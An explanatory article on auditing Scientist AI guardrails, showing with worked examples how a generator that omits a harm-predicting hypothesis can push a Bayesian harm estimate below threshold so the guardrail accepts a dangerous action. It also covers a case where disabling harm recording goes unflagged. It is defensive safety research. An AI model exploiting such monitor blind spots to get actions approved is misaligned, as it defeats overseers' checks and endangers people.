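# Auditing whether an AI guardrail has considered the hypotheses that predict harm

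## How a Scientist AI guardrail uses hypotheses to estimate harm

Scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence that explains data with hypotheses, reports probabilities, and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors set out the idea in February 2025, and that June he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it. One of its main intended uses is as a guardrail, a check on another AI system. When the other system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

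The harm estimate depends on which hypotheses the guardrail considers. If an action is dangerous only when a certain fact holds, and none of those hypotheses includes that fact, the estimate may be too low and the guardrail may accept an action it would otherwise have rejected. Any list of hypotheses leaves out many others, so auditors need a way to tell which omissions matter. They could count the omissions, or they could check whether each one changes the guardrail's decision and how much worse that makes the decision. No published audit seems to take exactly this second approach, and the case for it has to draw on Bayesian statistics, risk analysis and AI safety research.

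### The parts and their names

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the danger of AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, to their intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to them). They propose an intelligent system that has no goals and can do almost nothing except report probabilities.

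The 2025 design has two parts, both of which would be neural networks. A *world model* generates theories that would explain observations, written as statements about causes and effects. An *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is right. The inference machine could learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model produces, which is useful for rare and dangerous situations that real data hardly cover.

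LawZero's 2026 publications keep the two jobs but rename them. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a *generator* that explores hypotheses and an *estimator* that assigns probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these the Explainer and the Predictor. It adds a Scaffold, ordinary code that calls the other parts and controls what the system releases.

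| Job | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Fornasiere and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose hypotheses | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Assign probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |

The two versions match only roughly, because the 2025 world model is supposed to produce theories with their probabilities, whereas the Explainer only produces statements worth considering and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. Still, "generator" and "estimator" are the plainest of these names and fit both versions well enough.

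Fornasiere and colleagues separate the generator from the estimator because, they argue, only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator will evaluate them. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison is reassuring about bad hypotheses, since a verifier can reject a bad proof, but less so about missing ones, since the estimator cannot evaluate a hypothesis that the generator never submitted.

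The 2026 design also changes the training data, through a step called contextualization. Where a web page asserts some claim, the rewritten data record that a particular source made the claim at a particular time, and whether the claim is true becomes something for the system to infer. (Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes what looks like the same step under the name "truthification pipeline".)

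### What exists so far

Most of this is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for their paper, presents the work as a formal case based on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them. The case concerns the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and overlooking a hypothesis will often be such a mistake.

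Experimental results are scarce. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental paper, in which researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect and locate the disturbance, but the experiment did not test a Scientist AI. The page is incomplete (it lacks the July 2026 safety paper), so such a test may exist, but LawZero has apparently published none. The nearest evidence on hypothesis generation comes from older work, cited by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, with GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to produce objects in proportion to a score. Researchers had used them to generate causal models of data and sample them roughly according to their probability. Those theories were short and confined to particular domains, and the 2025 paper does not settle whether the methods scale.

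LawZero has received money and computing power faster than it has produced results. In July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for "training and evaluating core components" of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). Two months later the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini.

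Those first guardrails may differ a lot from the full design. The 2025 paper describes a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model to generate short explanations of risk, and a long-term plan to train a Scientist AI from scratch. The fine-tuned generator could inherit any tendency language models have to mention some dangers and omit others.

### Prior, likelihood and the averaged prediction

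The guardrail uses Bayesian arithmetic to estimate harm. In an invented example, an AI agent that looks after a company's servers asks to delete a folder that no person or program has opened for 60 days. The folder may be an unused leftover, or it may hold records that the payroll system reads once every 90 days.

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. In the 2025 design, simpler hypotheses have higher priors. Each additional bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior, so ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose the leftover hypothesis is simpler and has a prior of 75%, which leaves 25% for the payroll hypothesis.

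The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. A leftover folder would certainly go unopened for 60 days. A folder that payroll reads every 90 days would show a gap of at least 60 days on about one day in three. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.75 for the leftover hypothesis and about 0.083 for the payroll hypothesis. Rescaling these to add up to one gives *posterior weights* of 90% and 10%.

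Each hypothesis also gives a probability of harm. Let it be 0.1% if the folder is a leftover and 60% if payroll needs it. The *averaged prediction* multiplies each of these by the posterior weight and adds up the results:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(hypothesis | data) × P(harm | action, hypothesis)

In this example, the estimated probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the second hypothesis, which has only a 10% chance of being true.

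Without this averaging, a system would rely on the best single explanation, report a 0.1% chance of harm, and delete the folder. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues made the same point with two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts harm. A Bayesian system averages the two predictions, while an overconfident one arbitrarily picks one of the explanations. They add that ordinary ways of training neural networks don't prevent this overconfidence, because a network that assigns all its probability to one of several equally good explanations scores just as well in training as one that spreads it across them. The Bayesian training objective pushes the generator to cover every plausible hypothesis, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

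### From a probability to a decision

A guardrail turns the averaged prediction into a yes or a no by comparing it with a threshold. The 6.1% estimate is above a threshold of 1%, so the folder stays. The designers choose the threshold and specify which events count as harm. The exact rule differs from paper to paper, but all of them use a harm estimate and a threshold.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the Scaffold obtains the probability that releasing it would cause one of the harmful events, and the probability of the same events if it releases nothing. The comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer because of risks that exist whether or not it answers. In the example, the risk from releasing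 the figure is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the user receives a symbol that means "no prediction". A Scaffold can also run the guardrail on an action proposed by an untrusted agent.

The 2025 paper also applies the averaging to interpretations of the instructions. A safety rule in ordinary language can have several reasonable readings, and the generator is supposed to propose those too, so that the guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. Missing a reading is therefore the same kind of omission as missing a fact about payroll.

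### Why the generator has to select

The folder example needed only two hypotheses, but a real guardrail faces a practically endless number. There are about 10³⁰ different strings of 100 bits, and 100 bits can hold only a short description of how a company's computer systems depend on one another. Most of those strings are worthless as theories, but a system cannot tell which ones without examining them. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat averaging over all possible theories as intractable. They give the example of working out from wet grass whether it has rained. An exact answer has to account for every other kind of weather that could have wet the grass, as well as causes not mentioned in the question, such as a sprinkler.

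In the 2026 approach, the system samples several small sets of statements relevant to a given question. The Explainer proposes each set, the Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements, and the system averages over the sets. Bengio and colleagues say the Explainer is there for computational efficiency and is "not an independent source of truth".

The Predictor can also answer directly, in a single pass through the network, without producing a list of hypotheses that an auditor could inspect. A direct answer may draw on knowledge of a hazard that the Explainer never put into words. But the Explainer also chooses the statements from which the Predictor learns about unobserved causes during training, so the Predictor could well overlook the same hazards as the Explainer.

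A theory generator can develop a blind spot because of what the 2025 paper calls the *exploration challenge*. Most generative models learn from examples of what they are meant to produce. The theory generator has no such examples, only a score, prior times likelihood, which it can compute for any theory it tries. Bengio and colleagues compare its training to a visually impaired explorer with only an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world, where height stands for a theory's probability. The explorer can guess at new mountains from the pattern of those already climbed, and can get lucky, but cannot be sure of having found them all without standing on every spot on the map. The generator can likewise miss an entire region of good theories, and the scores of the theories it has found may not reveal the gap.

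Human scientists face the same problem, which is why scientific knowledge stays provisional. The proposed remedy is to give the Scientist AI all existing human theories as candidates to score. One acknowledged limit is that this does not guarantee the discovery of better theories. It only ensures that the system has not neglected a theory people had already proposed. Similarly, when a question involves someone's assertion of a claim, the 2026 design requires the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among its hypotheses. For example, if a memo about the folder mentions payroll, the Explainer must consider the payroll hypothesis.

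Both measures help with hazards that somebody has written down, but they do much less for a guardrail that vets new actions by capable AI agents in particular settings. There, the dangerous fact may be a local one, such as the payroll schedule, that isn't in any theory or memo.

### Three ways to get a harm estimate wrong

An estimate can be too low for reasons other than a missing hypothesis. In the folder example, the correct estimate is 6.1% and the threshold is 1%.

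The guardrail deletes the folder in each of three cases. If the generator never proposes the payroll hypothesis, the leftover hypothesis takes all the weight and the estimate drops to 0.1%. If the generator proposes it but the estimator gives it a weight of 1% instead of the correct 10%, the estimate is 0.7%. If the weight is right but the system puts the chance of harm when payroll needs the folder at 5% instead of 60%, the estimate is 0.6%.

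The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect some hypotheses to receive too little weight. Calculating how well a theory fits the data can take a lot of computation, and Bengio and colleagues expect approximate calculations to underestimate the fit of detailed, computationally demanding theories. Their example is quantum physics, which in principle covers large molecules but is so hard to compute with that the system would end up giving more weight to the rougher theories of chemistry. A long causal story about how a harmless-looking action ends in disaster may well be underweighted in the same way.

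The network may find a theory but get its details wrong, including its prediction of harm. This is closer to what the paper calls the *exploitation challenge*, which, according to the paper, may be easier to handle. Developers can estimate how far off the network's probabilities are likely to be, put a confidence interval around the harm estimate, and make the guardrail stricter where the interval is wide. It is doubtful that the interval would also widen when the network has missed a theory entirely.

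The 2026 system can return the Explainer's statements along with its answer, so an auditor can look up a hypothesis that has the wrong weight or harm figure. A hypothesis that the generator never proposed doesn't appear in that record, and this is the fault an audit for omissions has to find. Missing and underweighted hypotheses are hard to tell apart in the 2025 design, because the generator produces theories in proportion to their weight and a badly underweighted one rarely appears. The 2026 design makes this easier by separating the generator from the estimator. An auditor can add the payroll hypothesis by hand and let the estimator weigh it. If the harm estimate rises from 0.1% to 6.1%, only the generator was at fault. If it rises only to 0.7%, the estimator needs attention as well.

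## How a missing hypothesis shifts the estimated risk

When there are several hypotheses, omitting one can raise the harm estimate, lower it or hardly change it, depending on how much weight the missing hypothesis had and whether it predicts more harm than the others. In the folder example, the estimate was too low because there were only two hypotheses and the dangerous one was missing.

### Five hypotheses about a server

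Suppose the AI agent that looks after the company's servers now asks to switch off an old one. In this invented example, the guardrail's threshold is again 1%, and exactly one of five hypotheses about the server is true. The last two columns of the table give the guardrail's estimate and decision if the generator misses only that row's hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Weight × harm | Estimate if missing | Decision if missing |
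|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused: left over from a finished project | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 8.2% | Reject |
| Backup: takes over if another server fails | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 4.4% | Reject |
| Reports: holds data for a monthly report | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 3.7% | Reject |
| Refrigeration: runs the cooling in a medicine warehouse | 4% | 80% | 3.20% | 0.16% | Accept |
| Disconnected: already cut off from the network | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | Reject |

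With all five hypotheses, the averaged prediction is 3.35% (the sum of the weight × harm column), so the guardrail rejects the action. The refrigeration hypothesis has only 4% of the weight but contributes more than 95% of that total. It is also the only harm-flagging hypothesis, meaning one that puts the probability of harm above the threshold.

If the generator misses Backup, a quarter of the weight disappears. The remaining weights have to add up to one, so each grows by a third. Refrigeration goes from 4% to 5.3%, and the estimate rises to 4.4%. If the generator misses Refrigeration instead, only 4% of the weight disappears, but the estimate falls to 0.16% and the guardrail lets the agent switch off the server.

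### How far the estimate moves

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let p be the full estimate and m the missing mass, which is the total posterior weight of the missing hypotheses. Let h_O be the average harm that the missing hypotheses predict, weighted by their posterior weights, and let p_R be the estimate from the remaining hypotheses after their weights have grown to add up to one. The full estimate is a mixture of the two groups:

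p = (1 − m) × p_R + m × h_O

Subtracting this from p_R gives the error that the omission causes:

p_R − p = m × (p_R − h_O)

For Backup, the error is 0.25 × (4.4% − 0.2%), or 1.05 percentage points too high. For Refrigeration, it is 0.04 × (0.16% − 80%), or about 3.2 points too low. The estimate falls only if the missing hypotheses predict more harm, on average, than the remaining ones. It cannot fall by more than the missing mass, m, because a probability of harm cannot exceed one. But when the threshold is 1%, a missing mass of a few percent can still put the estimate below the threshold when the true risk is well above it.

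The formula also works when several hypotheses are missing. If the generator misses both Backup and Refrigeration, the missing mass is 29%, the missing hypotheses predict 11.2% harm on average, and the estimate drops to 0.14%. Omitting Backup alone raises the estimate, but only by giving more weight to Refrigeration, so the two errors don't partly cancel when both are missing.

These results follow from the arithmetic of weighted averages and don't come from the Scientist AI papers. They assume that the system rescales the remaining weights, as in the folder example. A system could instead leave the missing weight unassigned, which is equivalent to assuming that the missing hypotheses predict no harm. Its estimate would then never be too high. The estimate would be 3.3% without Backup and 0.15% without Refrigeration, so the guardrail would still make the same mistake.

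### Two more cautious rules

Even when no hypothesis is missing, averaging can lead the guardrail to accept an action that would probably cause harm under one of the hypotheses. If Refrigeration and Disconnected swapped weights, the full estimate would be 0.95% and the guardrail would accept the action, despite a 1% chance that the server is cooling medicines. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much risk the designers will tolerate. The true probability of harm would be either 80% or less than half a percent, so 0.95% is not a bound on it.

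Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for rules that give an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may outvote the member who is right. If it adopts the most pessimistic member's forecast, it can be sure that the true probability of harm is no higher. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the paper's rules also take their posterior weights into account.

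The paper tests averaging against two such rules. The *weight-times-harm rule*, based on Proposition 3.3, finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, then uses that theory's predicted harm alone as the estimate. In the server example, Refrigeration has the largest product, 3.2%, so the estimate is its predicted harm, 80%.

The *worst-case rule*, based on Proposition 4.5, uses the highest harm prediction within a *credible set* of theories. To build the set, the system ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their weights. The nth theory belongs to the set if

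weight of the nth theory ≥ α × (sum of the n largest weights)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With α at 3%, Refrigeration passes, because its weight of 4% is about 4.04% of a running total of 99%. Disconnected fails, because its weight is only 1% of the final total. The highest harm prediction in the set is Refrigeration's, and the estimate is again 80%.

Weights fall and the running total rises down the ranking, so once one theory fails the test, all later theories fail too. The credible set therefore consists of the theories at the top of the ranking, and it contains few of them unless α is very small. When α is 3% and the leading theory has 60% of the weight, the set can hold at most 17 theories, by the argument Bengio and colleagues use to show that it is finite.

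This way of building the set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The program gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it requests help from the demonstrator. In the paper's toy example, the program imitates a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. It starts with about half a million models of her behaviour, including the correct one, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program requested help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

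### What the bounds require

Proposition 3.3 assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. As data accumulate, the true theory's posterior weight then approaches one and at some point permanently exceeds that of every other theory. From then on the bound holds, because any other theory the rule selects has a smaller weight than the true theory but at least as large a product of weight and predicted harm. Its predicted harm must therefore be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

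The designers cannot tell from the proposition when they have reached that point. The assumption about the data is also unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that keeps learning and acting changes the data the guardrail receives.

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independent data and accepts a small probability, δ, that the bound will fail. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

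α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

The proof depends on how far unlucky data can lower the true theory's posterior weight. The probability that this weight ever drops below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ. Otherwise, the weight always stays above α. Since the running total never exceeds one, any theory with a weight above α passes the test for the credible set. The true theory is then in the set, so the highest harm prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

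Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and the designers want the bound to hold with 95% probability, so δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.5%. At an α of 3%, the designers could guarantee the bound only with a probability below 70%, and they would have no guarantee if the true theory's prior were 3% or less. The server example uses an α of 3%, so it illustrates the arithmetic but would make a poor safety case.

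Realistic priors may be far smaller than 10%. Under the Scientist AI's simplicity prior, a theory that takes 30 more bits to state has a prior about a billion times lower, and α would have to shrink to match. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, but the designers would have to estimate that prior without knowing which model is true. A very small α also admits many far-fetched theories, and in a simulated gambling task the guardrail then rejected almost every action.

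Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not need a credible set. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the server example, a prior of 10% and a δ of 5% give a bound of 3.2% ÷ 0.005, or 640%. A bound on a probability is useless once it exceeds 100%, so they prefer the worst-case rule, even though they expect its credible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

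### Why the true theory has to be included

Both propositions fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Proposition 3.3 requires the true theory's weight to overtake the others, but under Bayes' rule a weight that starts at zero stays there whatever the data. Proposition 4.5 requires a positive α smaller than δ times the prior, which is impossible when the prior is zero.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a system considers only two theories, that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first theory and each tail divides them by three, so the odds wander at random. The system will be almost certain of one false theory at some times and of the other at other times, however much data it sees. If some action is dangerous only when the coin is fair, neither theory predicts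 the danger, so none of the three rules can detect it.

Bengio and colleagues point out that part of the convergence result still holds when the true theory is not among those considered. With independent data, the posterior weight moves to the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the coin example, both theories are equally close. But this distance compares predictions of the observed data, and a theory can predict a server's network traffic very well and still be wrong about the medicines.

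*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes what happens when a Bayesian system's list of hypotheses omits the truth. The system's predictions of its observations can still be only a limited amount worse than those of any hypothesis on the list. Against a hypothesis with a prior of 10%, the total shortfall is at most about 3.3 bits, no matter how long the system runs. But its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and its conclusions about hidden variables and causes may be wrong. A guardrail depends on those conclusions because it has to estimate the risk of a harm that has not happened yet, often from causes that nobody has observed.

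The 2024 paper gives no such bound for the averaging rule, but the rule still relies on a similar assumption. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that averaging models by their posterior weights is optimal if the candidates together represent the full data-generating process and the prior is correct. Statisticians call a problem *M-complete* when a true model exists but is not among the candidates. A guardrail that lacks the true hypothesis is in much the same position.

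Sometimes the data cannot reveal that a hypothesis is missing. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories of the harm signal that a system learns from. In one, the signal means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that someone or something has recorded harm. The two theories make identical predictions while the recording works, so the data cannot favour either one. Their predictions differ for an action that disables the recording. If the generator proposes only the theory about recorded harm, that theory will fit every past observation, and the guardrail may fail to flag tampering with the recording as harmful.

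### Missing from the list

The 2026 safety paper requires the class of models to include at least one correct causal model. Scientist AI is supposed to meet this requirement by allowing a very wide range of theories. Bengio and colleagues let models use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* similarly summarises the 2024 results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior".

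This makes it more plausible that the true theory is in the class, but the generator also has to propose it. The refrigeration hypothesis can be stated in a sentence, and its prior may in principle be fairly high. If the generator never proposes it, a guardrail that computes with the generated list behaves as if that prior were zero. The propositions apply to a calculation over the whole class, so they do not cover a guardrail that works from an incomplete list.

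The 2024 paper lists several related open problems, including how to search for a cautious but plausible theory while the system is running and how to correct for errors in learned probabilities. Another is how to work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly. In the forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the co-authors agreed that the hard part is probably obtaining the oracle, a system that can supply the posterior and the harm estimates.

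### What an omission does to each rule

The bounds may no longer apply once a theory is missing, but the guardrail will still produce a number. For the server, the three rules give these estimates, with α at 3%:

| Rule | Nothing missing | Backup missing | Refrigeration missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3.35% | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| Weight-times-harm | 80% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Worst-case | 80% | 80% | 0.4% |

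All three rules reject the action in the first two columns and accept it in the last. The more cautious rules do not protect against this omission, and their estimates fall much further than the average does, because those estimates depended entirely on Refrigeration.

The weight-times-harm rule selects the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimated risk. Omitting any other theory leaves the estimate unchanged, because rescaling the remaining weights multiplies every product by the same number, which keeps their order the same. If the generator misses the selected theory, the rule selects the one with the next-largest product. Here that is Unused, which predicts a 0.1% chance of harm.

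Under the worst-case rule, the estimate can fall only if the missing theory predicts the most harm of any in the credible set. The running total stays the same for theories ranked above the missing one and shrinks for those ranked below it, which makes the test easier to pass. Rescaling makes no difference, because it multiplies a theory's weight and the running total by the same number. Every other member therefore stays in the set, and the estimate cannot fall if the one that predicts the most harm is among them. This property does not appear in the 2024 paper, but it follows directly from the paper's definition of the set.

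The estimate can rise, though, if an omission lets another theory into the credible set. At an α of 5%, Refrigeration falls just outside the set, so the worst-case rule gives an estimate of 0.4% and accepts an action that averaging would reject. If the generator omits Backup, Refrigeration's share of the running total rises from 4.04% to 5.4%, which brings it into the set and raises the estimate to 80%. The name "worst-case" is a little misleading, since the rule covers only the worst case among theories in the set.

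A different definition of the set would make the rule more fragile, because missing a harmless hypothesis could exclude a dangerous one that the generator did propose. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learning agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world models, taking just enough of them to cover more than a fixed share of the posterior weight. Suppose a guardrail used such a set with the share at 95.5%. With all five hypotheses, the top three cover only 95%, so the set also includes Refrigeration and the estimate is 80%. If the generator misses Disconnected, which predicts no harm and has 1% of the weight, the top three cover 96% of the remaining weight. Refrigeration then drops out and the estimate falls to 0.4%.

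The worst-case rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on how finely the generator divides up a danger. Suppose that instead of one Refrigeration hypothesis there are 40 versions, one for each cold room, each with a weight of 0.1% and a predicted harm of 80%. The average is still 3.35%, and missing one version would lower it only to about 3.27%. But at an α of 3%, none of the 40 versions passes the test for the credible set, so the worst-case rule puts the risk at 0.4% and accepts the action even though no hypothesis is missing. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule the guardrail uses before judging how much an omission matters.

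Suppose Unused is true and the generator misses it. The guarantee of Proposition 4.5 no longer applies, but the worst-case rule still gives an estimate of 80%, far above the true 0.1%. The bound fails only if the true theory is missing and every theory left in the credible set predicts less harm than it does. Under averaging, leaving out hypotheses lowers the estimate only if they predict more harm than the current estimate. An auditor can check whether a candidate hypothesis does so without knowing whether it is true.

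## Which omissions change a decision

An omission can change the harm estimate a lot without changing what the guardrail does. If the full estimate is 40% and omitting a hypothesis lowers it to 20%, a guardrail with a 1% threshold rejects the action either way. Close to the threshold, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

An omission is *decision-changing* if the guardrail would decide differently given the full set of plausible hypotheses. Whether an omission qualifies depends on the action, the threshold, the decision rule and the hypotheses that remain. Nobody has the full set, so an auditor would have to compare the generator's list with the fullest list available, including any hypotheses the audit finds. The definition and the formulas below assume the averaging rule and follow from its arithmetic. They don't come from the Scientist AI papers.

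### Probable, dangerous and decisive

In the server example, Unused has 60% of the posterior weight, but omitting it doesn't change the guardrail's decision. If the list omits only Refrigeration, which has 4%, it still covers 96% of the weight, but the guardrail switches off the cooling in a medicine warehouse. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) describes the same problem in machine learning, where standard methods are designed to approximate the whole posterior well but don't guarantee accuracy in the regions that are critical for a decision. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) points out that a decision rule optimal for the exact posterior may give a badly wrong answer when applied to an approximate one.

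A hypothesis that flags harm may not change the decision either. Suppose a sixth hypothesis is that the server controls a hospital's ventilators, with a predicted harm of 90% and a posterior weight of one in a million. Its predicted harm is far above the threshold, but it adds less than 0.0001 percentage points to the estimate.

An omission can turn a rejection into an acceptance only if at least one of the missing hypotheses is harm-flagging. The full estimate is a weighted average of the estimate from the remaining hypotheses and the harm that the missing ones predict. If the full estimate is above the threshold and the estimate from the remaining hypotheses is at or below it, the missing hypotheses must, on average, predict harm above it. An auditor looking only for wrong acceptances can therefore ignore omissions that contain no harm-flagging hypothesis.

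The closest precedent for the definition comes from nuclear regulation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants analysts to handle uncertainties in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how equipment failures and human errors could damage a reactor. Many uncertainties are relevant to a decision, but one counts as "key" only if it could push the result up to or past the acceptance limit.

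Under the guidance, the analyst first assumes that a doubtful event is certain to happen and recalculates the risk. In one example, the estimated frequency of core damage is 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 5 in 100,000. If the assumption multiplies the risk by less than about 1.7, the risk stays below the limit, so the doubt cannot be key by itself, whatever the event's real probability. Otherwise, the analyst calculates the "transitional" probability at which the risk would cross the limit and checks whether any credible model gives a probability that high.

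### How much weight can be missing

A guardrail has a transitional value too. As before, m is the missing mass, p_R is the estimate from the remaining hypotheses, and h_O is the average harm that the missing hypotheses predict. Let C be the threshold. The full estimate is p_R + m × (h_O − p_R). If p_R is no higher than C, the guardrail accepts the action, and the omission has changed the decision if the full estimate is above C. That happens when

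m > (C − p_R) / (h_O − p_R)

With Refrigeration missing, p_R is about 0.16% and h_O is 80%, so the transitional value is 0.84 ÷ 79.84, or about 1.1%. Refrigeration's weight is almost four times that. If its weight were 1% and the other hypotheses kept their relative weights, the guardrail would accept the action with or without it.

The table gives the transitional missing mass for a threshold of 1%.

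| Estimate from remaining hypotheses | Missing hypotheses predict 100% harm | 80% harm | 10% harm | 2% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.84% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.63% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The first column of results works like the pessimistic check for reactors. If the remaining hypotheses give an estimate of 0.16%, a missing hypothesis needs at least 0.84% of the weight to change the decision on its own, even if it makes harm certain. But the bottom row shows that an action close to the threshold can pass only because a hypothesis with a weight of about one in a thousand is missing.

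When the missing hypotheses predict near-certain harm and the remaining ones predict almost none, the formula reduces to m > C, so the tolerable missing mass is about the size of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, a generator that covers 99% of the posterior weight is not thorough enough, because the missing 1% could put the true estimate at about ten times the threshold. But a guardrail can miss half the weight and still be right to accept an action if the missing hypotheses predict no harm.

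Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a similar argument about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A calculated probability, they point out, holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The guardrail's overall risk is the same kind of weighted average, with the chance that a hypothesis is missing in place of the chance that the argument is flawed.

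Ord and his co-authors argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, though they accept that in general a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported. The same argument applies to guardrails. An accepted action's estimate is already below the threshold, often far below, so a missing hypothesis has much more room to raise it than to lower it.

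The paper also cites a statistical model that suggests how demanding a low threshold is. The model implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny of the top ones. This rate may not apply to a guardrail's lists of hypotheses, because a list differs from a paper and a dangerous gap differs from a retraction. But if dangerous gaps were about that common, they alone would create as much risk as the thresholds of 0.1% and 1% are supposed to allow in total.

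Using the formula requires a candidate hypothesis, or at least a guess at the missing mass. Drouin and colleagues face the same limit. Their pessimistic calculations work for omissions that analysts know about, and they leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. Leaving no margin means assuming that the list is complete. According to *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018), that assumption leads to systematic underestimates of risk, especially for new systems, where the known causes of accidents can be a small fraction of the total.

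For a guardrail, the margin would be a stricter working threshold. If the designers think up to 0.5% of the weight could be missing and predict certain harm, they would have to lower the working threshold from 1% to about 0.5%. If they think more than 1% could be missing, no working threshold is low enough, so the guardrail would have to reject everything.

### What a changed decision costs

Two omissions that both change a decision can do very different amounts of damage. To compare them, an auditor needs to know the gains and losses that set the threshold. Suppose that switching off the server saves the company 1 unit and that harm costs it 100. If the probability of harm is p, accepting the action has an expected value of 1 − 100p and rejecting it has a value of zero. The two are equal when p is 1%, which is why the threshold is 1%.

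Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model of treatment applies the same reasoning to medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give its formula in *The threshold model revisited*, though they note that doctors have not used the model widely. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For the guardrail, rejecting an action corresponds to treating a patient. Rejecting a harmful action avoids a loss of 100 but forgoes a benefit of 1, so B is 99. Rejecting a harmless action forgoes the benefit of 1, so H is 1. The guardrail should therefore reject an action when the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

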